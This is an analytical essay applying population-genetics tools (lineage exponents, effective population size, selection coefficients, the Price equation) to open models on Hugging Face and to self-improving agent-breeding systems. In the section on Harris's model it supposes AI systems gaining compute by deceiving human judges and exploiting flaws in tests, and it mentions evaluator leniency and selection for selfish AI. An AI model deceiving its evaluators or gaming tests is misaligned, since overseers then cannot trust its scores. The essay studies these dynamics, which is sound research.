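Several systems have since extended these two. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on better coders also being better at modifying themselves, which may not hold if the agents are bred for another task. The agents in *Hyperagents* can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the Hyperagents researchers measured an agent's skill at producing successors. They kept the modifying agent fixed, let it generate new agents,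 chose the one that scored best on one set of tests and measured its performance on another set.

*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) instead reports the average over all descendants, including those that solve nothing. Adding predictions of how a modification would turn out raised the average share of tasks solved over 40 generations from 17.0% with Hyperagents to 29.5% in the median run. The share of descendants good enough for a full evaluation rose from 5% to 45%. The average matters more than the best child's score if every child goes on to run and reproduce, but the best score is the one to measure if a breeder keeps only the best child.

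*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sometimes shows an agent that has failed a task how an agent from another line handled it. The failing agent then adapts whatever helped to its own code. The system raised the Polyglot score of agents built on a small Qwen model from 50.8% to 93.3%. But the family tree records only the modified agent as the parent and leaves out the agent it learned from, much like a model whose outputs someone uses for distillation. So even a program that logs every new agent and its parent can undercount an agent's influence.

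Breeding also tends to overstate improvement, because it selects agents partly for lucky test results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated what would happen if none of the modifications helped. By their formula, 80 useless modifications would still produce a new record score about four times. If scores vary by a standard deviation of 3 points from test to test, the winner after 99 useless modifications would appear 7.5 points better than the original agent. These figures assume independent errors, so real runs may differ.

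The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot fit this pattern. Its best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in breeding but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Most of the improvement was real, though. The best agent bred on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. In a larger run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores rose 8.2 points on the benchmark used for breeding and 5.3 points on a set of unseen tasks.

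It is harder to show that agents have become better at producing successors. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks may be easier to improve than one that solves 90%, so the size of each agent's next gain doesn't show which agent is better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four did this.

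*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), one of the four, made two copies of a system and had the original improver work on one and an updated improver work on the other. The original improver added 4.9 points on average across four benchmarks, and the updated one added 7.2. Because both improvers started from identical systems, this is good evidence of a difference in the quality of their offspring.

If the judge evolves too, it could become more lenient, and scores would then rise without any improvement in the agents. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewing agent alongside the coding agents. According to Chen and colleagues, the system guards against growing leniency by checking new reviewers against fixed answers.

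### Harris's model of self-designing AI

In these experiments, researchers choose how an agent's score determines its number of offspring. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, considers a more general case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, published in April 2026. In this case, AI systems design their successors, and a system's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its successors.

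Harris represents the possible programs as an infinite tree. Each program m designs successor n with some probability Qₙₘ, and humans control its fitness fₘ but not what it designs. The amount of computing power running program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ(t)

Each program's computing power is multiplied by its fitness and divided among its successors. Because the process forms a tree, no program appears twice. A design can survive only if a program designs a copy of itself, which counts as a new program.

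To measure long-term success, Harris starts with one unit of computing power running program n and follows all its descendants. If they have Zₙ(s) units between them after s generations, the program's lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is the factor by which the line grows per generation in the long run. It equals the geometric mean, across generations, of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. Lo and Zhao also used a geometric mean for long-run growth, but in their case growth varied because of luck, while here it varies because descendants differ from their ancestors. The limit may not exist if a line's growth never stabilizes, so Harris uses upper and lower bounds in that case.

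A program's lineage exponent can't be higher than its parent's, since the program's descendants are also the parent's descendants. It can be lower, and any line whose exponent is lower than the original ancestor's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but its children and all later descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. Each starts with one unit of computing power:

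| Generation | A's line | B's line | A's line with 10% locked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 57.7 | 5,911 |

If we ignore the last column for now, A begins with twice B's fitness but has a lineage exponent of 1.1, compared with B's 1.5. B's line overtakes A's in the fourth generation and has 89% of their combined computing power by the tenth.

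Harris shows that average fitness need not rise. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, fitness can fall towards zero because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris also uses the Price equation to show that average fitness never falls in a standard biological model without mutation. That model is a poor guide to self-designing AI because a successor may be very different from its parent.

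Even in biology, large mutations can prevent the fittest type from winning, an effect called "survival of the flattest". In Harris's version, fitness forms a peak, and mutations move offspring away from the top. With two mutating traits, a peak of height 1.5 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a long-run growth factor of 0.57, while a peak of height 1 that is about three times as wide gives 0.73. The lower peak wins because more offspring stay near its top. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

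Harris then looks for conditions that would prevent fitness from falling. One is that every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. This guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least η times the maximum reachable fitness. If η is 10% and the maximum fitness is 3, the guaranteed factor is 0.3, and a population with that growth factor would lose 70% of its computing power every generation.

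A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the maximum reachable value, and nearly all the computing power ends up with programs whose fitness is close to that maximum.

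The last column of the table shows why. If 10% of A's offspring are locked copies, they have only 0.3 units in the first generation, but they triple every generation after that. By the tenth, A's line has 99% of the combined computing power, even though most of A's original children were unfit. Without an upper limit on fitness, large numbers of unfit programs can keep reappearing, because a new program may be so fit that its offspring, including the unfit ones, outnumber all earlier programs.

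Developers can easily keep an exact copy of a model, but they can't keep its fitness constant. Most of Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from its recent models. If people give an unchanged model less computing power as rivals improve, it isn't locked in Harris's sense, and the theorem doesn't apply. Harris's mathematical model also leaves out merging, communication between AI systems, and systems that adjust their designs to what people or rivals do.

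Harris also considers what happens if people give computing power to systems that only seem useful. If fitness is the sum of one contribution from real capability and another from deceiving human judges, and the two evolve independently, both reach their maximum under η-locking. Harris suggests that automatic tests could remove the pressure to deceive human judges, although systems might still learn to exploit flaws in the tests.

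### Whether benchmark gains are fitness

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, treats performance itself as fitness. Spiro collected 935 ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component of a model and measure the effect on its performance:

effect = (score after the change − original score) / original score

If removing a component lowers a model's score from 80 to 76, the effect is −5%. Spiro compares these effects with the fitness effects of mutations. Of 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% were harmful, 19% made little difference and 13% helped. The share of harmful changes was similar to that in some viruses, but only 1% to 6% of mutations were beneficial in the organisms Spiro used for comparison. Spiro attributes the difference to engineers testing changes they expect to help.

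That explanation is doubtful because an ablation usually removes something engineers added on purpose, so most removals would be harmful whether or not AI evolves like living things. Spiro also concedes that the overall shape of the distribution could be a general feature of systems built from parts.

The 13% may not be reliable either. None of the 140 experiments that Spiro collected by hand showed a benefit, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that an AI model extracted from papers. Spiro thinks the hand-collected set was too narrow, but extraction errors could also explain the difference. For example, the formula counts a rise in an error rate as an improvement unless someone reverses the sign.

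Even accurate effects on performance would be effects on fitness only if better performance led to more copies or descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine it does, because the selection rule favours high scores. That link ended with the experiment, since Zhang and colleagues didn't deploy the agents they bred in real software projects. In the market, people also consider price. Suppose model A solves 60% of a firm's tasks at $1 per attempt, and model B solves 50% at $0.50. If an employee has to fix each failure, the average cost per task is

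- A: $1.00 + 0.4 × cost of fixing a failure
- B: $0.50 + 0.5 × cost of fixing a failure

B is cheaper for firms that spend less than $5 to fix each failure, and A is cheaper for firms that spend more. A large market contains both kinds, so improving A's benchmark score might win it many new customers or very few, depending on how many firms spend close to $5.

Distribution can matter even more. Google can put Gemini into its search engine even if none of the people searching have compared it with another model. On Hugging Face, small models get most of the downloads because more people have the hardware to run them, although larger models generally score higher. A score is therefore one of several traits that affect fitness, and it may matter a lot in one part of the market and hardly at all in another.

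Researchers could measure how much benchmark scores influence the number of derivatives a model gets by adapting Wang and colleagues' method. They could take open models of similar size released in the same quarter, record their benchmark scores at release, and count their derivatives a year later. A correlation of 0.3 would mean that scores accounted for 9% of the variation in derivatives. Comparing models with similar prices, licences and developers would show whether the score itself led to more derivatives, or whether well-known companies tend to release models that both score well and attract users. The result might not last, because developers who trained their models for the benchmark could raise their scores without making the models more useful.

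## Counting generations, lineages and population size

A year after a model's release, its newest descendants might be one generation removed from it or a dozen. The effects of selection compound with each generation, so a type with 5% more offspring than its rival gains 5% on it in one generation and 80% in twelve. Population size also matters because luck has more influence in small populations.

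### Generation time

Biologists commonly define generation time as the average age of mothers when their offspring are born, according to *A New Approach to the Generation Time in Matrix Population Models*. For an open model, age can run from the day of release, and a birth is the release of a derivative:

generation time = sum of the parents' ages at each birth / number of births

If a base model has four fine-tunes that appear 1, 2, 3 and 10 months after its release, its generation time is 16 / 4 = 4 months.

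With more than one parent, the average age at reproduction can be taken over births or over parents. Suppose model A has one fine-tune at the age of 1 month, and model B has nine at the age of 11 months. The average over the ten births is 10 months, but the average over the two parents is 6. *The Equivocal Mean Age of Parents in a Cohort* argues that the standard method, averaging over births, systematically overestimates the age at which a typical parent reproduces. Averaging over births still seems better for counting the generations between an ancestor and a present-day model, because nine of the ten fine-tunes descend from B.

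Jonasson, Härkönen and colleagues (2022) show in *A unifying framework for estimating generation time in age-structured populations* that three common definitions of generation time can differ by up to several years on the same data.

Rapid growth also lowers the average age of parents, because most potential parents are young. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that the number of models on Hugging Face was doubling every 22 weeks in 2022, so about half of them were less than 22 weeks old. Parents would have been young on average even if every model kept having offspring for years.

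### Four clocks

Lo and Zhao put the cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year. With human generations of 25 to 30 years, that gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation.

Public releases are easier to date than training runs. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet about three months later in May, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about four months after that in September. Turnover was still fast in 2026, when models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of the company's revenue.

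The gap between releases equals the generation time only if each release descends from the one before. Suppose two companies each release a model every two months for a year. The first company fine-tunes its latest release each time, so its generation time is two months. The second makes all six releases from one base model, which is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months old at the successive releases. Its generation time is the average of those ages, seven months. After a year, its newest model is one generation from the base, compared with six at the first company. Outsiders usually can't tell which approach a developer is using.

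For fine-tunes of open models, researchers can subtract the parent's upload date from the child's to get the parent's age when the child was uploaded. Laufer and colleagues warn that Hugging Face began recording these dates only in March 2022 and gave every older model that same date. This method would therefore understate the age of a 2019 model by about three years for each later fine-tune.

Agent-breeding programs run much faster. Zhang and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, or one every 4.2 hours. Since it worked on two at a time, each took about 8.4 hours to make and test. There were fewer generations than agents, because the system could choose a parent from any point in the run. If it had chosen at random from the archive, the average parent would have been about three and a half days old, and the last agents would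 have been about four generations from the first. The actual rule favoured agents without children, which tend to be newer, so the generation time was probably shorter.

| Clock | Time between births or releases | Generation time |
|---|---|---|
| Training and deployment of leading models | Three months to a year | The same, if each model descends from the last |
| Releases of Claude Sonnet in 2025 | Three to four months | Unknown without the models' ancestry |
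| Fine-tunes on Hugging Face | Minutes, across the whole site | About a month in the deepest family trees, longer in most |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | 4.2 hours | Up to a few days |

### Why the unit of time matters

How much AI could change within a human lifetime depends on the number of generations, and the range of 25 to 120 is wide enough to change the answer. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, AI systems lose 5% of their offspring in every cycle by helping people, and get nothing in return. After 50 cycles, their ratio to selfish rivals falls to about 8% of its starting level. With the same loss per cycle, the figure would be 28% after 25 cycles and 0.2% after 120.

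Another of the paper's examples concerns people's ability to manage without AI, which they need to penalize systems that misbehave. Keeping that ability is a burden, and it benefits people only when AI systems fail. If failures occur in 0.2% of AI cycles, people keep enough independence to make good behaviour advantageous for AI systems only when a human generation contains at least 64 cycles. A generation is long enough for that many three-month cycles, but not for that many yearly ones.

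Lo and Zhao warn that the ideal share of helpful instances in their simulation, one half, also depends on the length of a cycle. Suppose each cycle lasted a year, with a 5% chance of failure and a 10% reduction in offspring for instances that help people. If a researcher switched to three-month cycles, the chance of failure per cycle would fall to 1.3%. If helping still reduced offspring by 10% per cycle, the ideal share would drop to 13%. If the 10% was a yearly reduction, it would become 2.6% per cycle, and the ideal share would be about 49%. So a researcher who changes the cycle length has to know which rates in the model are yearly and convert all of them.

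### How long models stay active

A model that people abandon quickly has little time to leave offspring. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) estimated how long people stay engaged with a model on Hugging Face. They collected 1,122,334 models by 247,838 authors, along with the comments and proposed changes that users posted between May 2022 and December 2024. Activity on a model lasted 43.49 days on average.

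That average covers only a small minority of models. Only 94,997 models, or 8.5%, had any comments or proposed changes, and those had about three each. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, most of the discussion came in the first 50 days. Larger communities tended to decline more steeply.

Users often moved from one model to the next together. Choksi and colleagues followed people who run models with MLX, Apple's software for machine learning on its own chips. Discussion surged around each new model and then died away.

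Bots and occasional late comments make the six-week figure too long, while the growth in model releases makes it too short. People released about 15 times as many models in the last three months of the study as in the first three, so many models were only weeks old when the data ended, and their discussions may have continued.

A model can be useful long after people stop discussing it. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models in August 2026 dated from 2022, and a developer can fine-tune a four-year-old model without posting a comment. Six weeks is a reasonable estimate of how long a typical discussion lasts, but using it as a model's lifespan or generation time would make evolution on Hugging Face look much faster than it is.

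### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many generations open models have gone through. Hugging Face returns at most 1,000 models per request, so they paged through successive lists to collect all 1.86 million. Where a model's tags named a parent, they linked the two and recorded whether the child was a fine-tune, quantization, adapter or merge.

In IBM's Granite tree of 147 models over five generations, only two first-generation fine-tunes had children. One had many more than the other, and most later branches grew from it. The ten largest trees in the study grew along S-shaped curves, adding few models at first, then many in a short time, before levelling off. Most models in such a family appear during the steep middle period, so a researcher who measures growth then and extends it forward will predict far too many descendants.

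Most trees are wide and shallow, because a popular model has many direct derivatives but few of those have derivatives of their own. Among 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent, 40,922 (21%) also had a recorded grandparent and 10,965 (6%) a great-grandparent. The average fine-tune was therefore about 1.3 generations below the top of its tree.

A few trees are nearly 40 generations deep. If one of those grew between March 2022 and 2025, when the study appeared, it averaged about one generation a month. Such depth may be weak evidence of competition, though, since one developer who uploads 40 successive versions of a project would produce the same pattern.

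The trees also omit the links between a developer's own base models. Laufer and colleagues note that two sizes of Qwen1.5 count as unrelated because neither lists the other as its parent. A new version of Qwen also starts a new tree if Alibaba trains it from scratch, even if the training recipe is nearly the same. The trees will therefore lead users to overestimate the number of separate lineages and miss the generations that matter most to the leading developers.

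### Why siblings resemble each other

In Laufer and colleagues' data, two fine-tunes of the same parent are more alike than either is like the parent. Random changes can't explain this. If a parent has 100 tags and each child changes ten of them at random, each child shares 90 tags with the parent, but the two children share only about 81 with each other. The data look more like a case where both children change the same ten tags in the same way, so they share all 100 tags with each other but only 90 with the parent.

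There were nearly 120 million pairs of siblings, too many to compare them all, so the researchers compared a weighted sample. They scored similarity in six ways, using three formulas on both the tags and the longer documentation. Each time, models of the same generation, including cousins, tended to be more alike than models a generation apart.

Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. Parent and child had different licences in 15% of 320,065 cases, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to more permissive ones. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long.

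Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressure from markets and developers' habits. That may be right for licences and languages, but about 30% of derivative models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. This supports the simpler explanation that many siblings are alike because people made or uploaded them with the same software.

### Candidate population sizes

The population of AI systems could be anywhere from a handful to millions, depending on what counts as an individual:

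| Individuals | Rough number | Why the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | A handful | One developer's models can succeed or fail separately |
| Mainline open language models | About 1,500 | It leaves out hosted models and most derivatives |
| Repositories on Hugging Face | 2.96 million in August 2026 | Many are near-copies, and most have few downloads |
| Running copies | Probably millions, if each answer in progress counts as one | Copies of one checkpoint are identical and can all fail together |

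The second figure is the number of models that Lambert and Brand tracked. The third was 74,970 in October 2022. Hugging Face put it at more than two million by the end of 2025, and it then grew by almost another million in eight months.

Luck matters much more in a population of five developers than in one of two million repositories. If a lawsuit unrelated to its models' behaviour closed one of five equally successful developers, a fifth of the population would disappear. The effect of a hobbyist deleting one of two million repositories would be too small to measure.

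Even two million individuals can behave like a small population if a few of them produce nearly all the offspring. Biologists account for this with the effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. Sewall Wright introduced it in 1931, according to *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*.

### Calculating effective population size

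In the simplest idealized population, each offspring's parent is drawn at random from N equally likely individuals. Whichever parent one offspring has, a second offspring has a 1/N chance of having the same one, so N is one divided by the chance that two offspring share a parent.

In a real population some parents have more offspring than others, but the same calculation works. If parent 1 has a share x₁ of all the offspring, the chance that two randomly chosen offspring both come from it is about x₁². Adding up the chances for all the parents gives

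effective size = 1 / (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + …)

This effective size is the inverse of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, calculated from shares of offspring instead of market shares. If one of ten parents has 55% of the offspring and the other nine have 5% each, the sum of the squared shares is 0.325 and the effective size is about 3.

*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) applies the idea to skills and customs that people copy from one another. In a village of 1,000 people where everyone in the next generation learns from one of ten randomly chosen role models, the effective size is 10. In general, the effective size equals the number of role models, however many people learn from them.

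A brief shortage of parents has a lasting effect. In another of Deffner and colleagues' examples, one population has 1,000 members but fell to 10 members ten generations ago, while a second has always had 500. The first has an effective size of only about 92. Similarly, a short period in which nearly everyone built on the same few base models could strongly influence which traits survived, even if developers later had thousands to choose from.

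### Two million repositories as a population of 813

Nobody has published every Hugging Face model's share of the offspring, but we can estimate it roughly from downloads if we suppose that a new model's chance of descending from any existing model equals that model's share of downloads. In the spring 2026 figures, 200 of about two million models had 49.6% of all downloads.

The effective size would be largest if the 200 popular models had equal shares and the rest did too, because unequal shares make the sum of squares bigger. Each of the 200 would then have 0.496 / 200 = 0.248% of the offspring:

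- The popular models contribute 200 × 0.00248² = 0.00123.
- The other 1,999,800 contribute 0.504² / 1,999,800 = 0.00000013.
- The effective size is 1 / 0.00123 ≈ 813.

Two million repositories would therefore drift like an idealized population of at most about 813. The 1.9998 million less popular models together have just over half of the offspring. They hardly affect the result, because two offspring would almost never share one of them as a parent.

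The true figure would be lower, since the 200 models don't have equal shares. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the image tool adetailer alone has 2.9% of downloads. If one of the 200 had that share and the other 199 split the rest of the 49.6% equally, the effective size would fall to about 516.

The family trees allow a more direct calculation of effective size. The 191,072 fine-tunes in Laufer and colleagues' data form 18.25 billion possible pairs, of which 119.8 million, or one in 152, share a parent. The effective size is therefore about 152. Even this may be too high for any single year, because a fine-tune from 2022 and one from 2025 are less likely to share a parent than two from the same month. It could also be too low, because the data leave out fine-tunes with no recorded parent, which may come from a wider range of models.

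Grouping models into families lowers the number again, to about two when calculated from each family's share of new derivatives in February 2026. A study therefore has to state whether it counts models or families as individuals.

### What the example assumes

The download example assumes that parentage follows downloads. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) gives this some support, finding that more popular models tend to have more descendants, but the match is far from exact. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most-downloaded model was a filter that detects explicit images, while the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most children. Automated downloads add to the mismatch.

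A more serious problem is that unequal success doesn't always come from luck. Wright wrote that parents may leave very different numbers of offspring "either through selection or merely accidental causes", and both reduce the effective size. If developers build on those 200 models because they work better, much of the inequality comes from selection for whatever makes them better. The figure of 813 is a fair guide to drift only for traits unrelated to a model's popularity, such as a flaw nobody has noticed. If a few of the popular models happened to have the flaw, it would spread with them by chance.

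*The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* distinguishes two kinds of effective size. The one used here is based on shared parents. The other is based on how much the mix of types changes by chance, and it is larger in a growing population. If two models with different licences each had about half a million fine-tunes, half of all pairs of fine-tunes would share a parent, so the first effective size would be two. But the split between the licences would stay very close to 50:50, as it would in a population of a million. In the download example the two effective sizes are nearly equal, because almost all the chance variation comes from which models happen to be popular.

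### Merges and distillation

The offspring discussed so far each have one parent. A merged model has at least two, and Laufer and colleagues kept only the first parent listed when they measured the depth of their trees. Merges are still much rarer than fine-tunes, but each one can join two families. If they became common, nearly every model on Hugging Face might belong to a single connected family, and we could no longer count lineages by counting separate trees.

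The formula for effective size can still work when a model has more than one parent, if each parent receives fractional credit. A researcher would pick one inherited piece of each of two offspring at random and calculate the chance that both pieces came from the same parent, rather than check whether the offspring share a parent. If one offspring is a merge of 70% model A and 30% model B, and the other is an ordinary fine-tune of A, the chance is 0.7.

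When one agent borrows from another without merging with it, the connection is harder to trace. The Mendel Gödel Machine's family tree leaves out the agents that others learn from. Liu and colleagues explain that the system doesn't copy source files from those agents, so comparing two agents' code might not reveal the connection either.

Distillation could change the numbers far more, because the outputs of one popular model can be used to train thousands of others that appear unrelated. Suppose every new model inherited 30% of its behaviour from the outputs of the same hosted model and the rest from parents distributed as in the download example. The chance that two randomly chosen pieces of behaviour both came from the hosted model would be 0.3² = 9%. The effective size would then be about 11 instead of 813, even though the recorded family trees would be the same.

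## Calculating relative fitness and testing what caused it

Qwen's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Researchers can use a short calculation to turn shares like these into a rate and compare it across contests, but finding out what caused the difference is much harder.

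### The selection coefficient

A type with a constant advantage doesn't gain the same number of percentage points in every generation. The plant with a relative fitness of 1.25 went from 50% of the population to 56% and then 61%, but it would gain much less per generation once it had 95%. Its odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, grow more regularly. They go from 1 to 1.25 to 1.56, so their natural logarithm rises by 0.22 every generation. That steady rise is the selection coefficient, s:

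s = [ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))] / t

Here p₁ and p₂ are the type's shares at two dates, and t is the time between them. To use the formula, a researcher chooses two types, finds their shares at both dates, calculates the change in log odds and divides by the time. In this example one type is a model family and the other is every other family combined:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
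| Starting share | 1% (January 2024) | 44% (August 2024) |
| Starting log odds | −4.60 | −0.24 |
| Share in February 2026 | 69% | 11% |
| Log odds in February 2026 | 0.80 | −2.09 |
| Months between | 25 | 18 |
| s per month | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Time for the odds to double or halve | Double in 3.2 months | Halve in 6.7 months |

So Qwen gained about as much on its rivals each month as the plant did each generation. Its relative fitness per month is e^0.22, or about 1.24. Multiplying s by the generation time converts it to a figure per generation. With a generation time of four months, s would be 0.86 and relative fitness about 2.4.

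To compare Qwen with Llama alone, the formula uses the ratio of their shares instead of the odds. Llama had 25% of new derivatives in November 2023. If it still had 25% in January 2024, the ratio of Qwen to Llama went from 0.04 to 6.3 in 25 months, and s was 0.20 a month. Subtracting Llama's −0.10 in the table from Qwen's 0.22 would give the wrong answer, because those figures cover different periods and compare each family with a different set of rivals.

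The estimates of s depend heavily on the dates chosen. The table measures Llama's decline from its best month, and measuring from November 2023 instead gives −0.04 a month. Lambert and Brand report that Llama held steady at about 10% from May 2025, so nearly all of its fall came in the nine months before that, at about −0.22 a month. Qwen had at least 40% from May 2025. If it had exactly 40% that month, its s was 0.26 a month up to then and 0.13 afterwards. The last month in the table may also be unusual, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Plotting the log odds for every month would show these changes, while a calculation from two dates does not.

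### Births, totals and zeros

A family's share of new derivatives is its share of births, which can change much faster than its share of models in use. Suppose families A and B each have 1,000 models in use and are each adding 10% a month. If A's birth rate then doubles to 20%, A adds 200 models the next month and B adds 100. A's share of births jumps from 50% to 67%, but its share of models in use rises only from 50% to 52%. A's log odds rise by 0.69 for births and 0.09 for models in use. If the new birth rates continue, both log odds then rise by 0.09 a month.

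The formula therefore gives the same answer for births as for living models only while each family's birth rate per model stays constant. Qwen's rate probably changed, because Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen 3 in April 2025, and each release gave developers new models to build on. Qwen's coefficient of 0.22 describes how fast the family grew, including growth from Alibaba releasing more parent models, so it doesn't show that a typical Qwen model had that advantage over a typical rival. Birth counts also don't measure how quickly people abandon the models they have made.

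Cumulative totals have the opposite problem, because they respond too slowly. In September 2025 Qwen had 325.4 million downloads and Llama had 323.7 million. By March 2026 they had 942.1 million and 476.0 million, a ratio of about two to one. But over those six months Qwen gained 617 million downloads and Llama gained 152 million, a ratio of four to one. Llama's total still included its downloads from when it was the more popular family.

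If both families kept adding downloads at that pace for another six months, Qwen's total would be 2.5 times Llama's. A researcher using totals would calculate an s of 0.11 a month for the first six months and 0.04 for the next six, and might conclude that Qwen's advantage was shrinking, even though neither family's monthly downloads had changed. It is usually better to use the number of new downloads, calculated by subtracting each total from the next.

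The formula also fails when a share is zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Llama's recorded share of OpenRouter tokens, for example, was 37.4% in January 2025 and zero in August, when no Llama model made the top ten. If its true share in August was 2%, s was −0.48 a month, and if it was 0.1%, s was −0.91. Some researchers replace zeros with a small number, but here the choice of number would largely determine the answer. It is better to report a limit, such as "−0.48 or lower if Llama had at most 2%". New models all start from zero, so the calculation for a new model should start with its first month with a measurable share.

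### Separating selection from transmission change

The selection coefficient measures how quickly one type replaces another. Researchers often want to know instead why a trait, such as a tendency to flatter users, is becoming more or less common. It could spread because flattering models have more offspring, or because developers make the offspring more flattering than their parents. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the two:

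change in average z = Cov(w / w̄, z) + average of (w / w̄) × Δz

- z is the value of the trait in a parent.
- w is the number of offspring that parent has, and w̄ is the average number per parent, so w / w̄ is its relative fitness.
- Δz is the average value of the trait in that parent's offspring minus the parent's own value.
- Cov is the covariance across parents, which is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring.

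The covariance is the selection term, and the rest is transmission change. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives a short derivation that first weights each parent by its share of the offspring. If all offspring were exact copies, the weighted average of the parents' traits would be the next generation's average, so the difference between the weighted and unweighted averages is the effect of selection. The derivation then adds transmission change, which is the average difference between parents and their offspring, using the same weights.

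Suppose there are three models, and researchers test how often each one agrees with a user's false claim:

| Parent | Agrees with false claims | Offspring | Offspring's average | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| B | 40% | 3 | 30% | −10 |
| C | 60% | 6 | 40% | −20 |

The parents' average is 40%. Weighted by number of offspring, it is (1 × 20 + 3 × 40 + 6 × 60) / 10 = 50%, so selection adds 10 points. The average change during transmission, weighted the same way, is (1 × 0 + 3 × −10 + 6 × −20) / 10 = −15 points. The offspring's average is 40 + 10 − 15 = 35%.

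In this example the most agreeable model has the most offspring, yet the next generation is less agreeable. A researcher who saw only the fall from 40% to 35% might conclude that selection favoured candour. The weights also matter, because the simple average of the three values of Δz is −10, and using it would make the two effects wrongly appear to cancel out.

The equation can include survival as well as reproduction. Lewens (2024) explains in *Cultural selection* that Price meant it to cover cases like a shopper who keeps some apples and throws others away. If models A, B and C all stayed in use, each would count as one of its own offspring, with its trait unchanged. Selection would then add 7.7 points and transmission change would subtract 11.5.

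### How much of the change is selection

In genetics, transmission change is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA accurately and mutations aren't biased towards useful traits. A steady trend towards a useful trait is therefore good evidence of selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) argues that this inference fails for culture, because people change what they learn, often in the same direction.

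Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In the first version, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they chose singers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they preferred singers with complex songs but simplified what they learned enough to outweigh that preference. Average complexity fell in almost the same way each time, although selection favoured simple songs in the first version, had no effect in the second and favoured complex songs in the third.

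Nettle also cites experiments in which each person learns a story or a set of words and passes it to the next person. Everyone has exactly one successor, so there can be no selection. Regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms still emerge within a few steps. Nettle concludes that transmission change may explain much of what looks like design in human culture.

This argument seems even stronger for AI, since developers change models on purpose and can measure the result before release. The close resemblance between sibling fine-tunes also suggests a lot of transmission change. These changes needn't be improvements. *Culture without copying or selection* makes this point about convergent transformation, in which some changes are more likely than others whether or not they improve anything. Fine-tuners who use the same software could unintentionally change thousands of models in similar ways.

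Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, agrees that a trend doesn't prove selection, but replies that it doesn't prove transformation either. For example, violin makers changed the sound holes from circles to the modern f-shape over several centuries. The changes in each generation were small enough to be accidents of manufacture, and later makers copied the violins that sounded better. When two nineteenth-century makers tried to design better violins from scientific principles, the results sounded worse. Selection could improve the holes without anyone understanding why some shapes worked better.

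Both arguments could be right about different traits of AI models. Developers know how to train a model to handle longer documents, so transmission change probably explains most of the increase in that ability. They may not know which details of a model's tone make people keep using it, and selection could spread those details without anyone noticing.

Mesoudi's simulations suggest one way to distinguish selection from biased transformation. Selection worked faster in larger populations, which contained more variation, but population size did not affect biased transformation. A researcher could check whether a trait spreads faster in model families with thousands of fine-tunes than in families with dozens. The comparison would need to account for large families also attracting different developers. The shape of the growth curve is a less reliable guide, since both processes can produce an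 S-curve.

Mesoudi notes that the Price equation's transmission term can include effects other than transformation, such as a change in the environment, unless selection is weak and doesn't depend on how common a type is. Lewens raises the more basic problem that the equation requires offspring to be countable but doesn't require them to resemble their parent. Suppose many inventors see a bad gadget, think they can do better, and all build something resembling a good gadget that none of them has seen. Counting the new gadgets as the bad one's offspring makes the bad one look very fit, even though it passed on none of its features.

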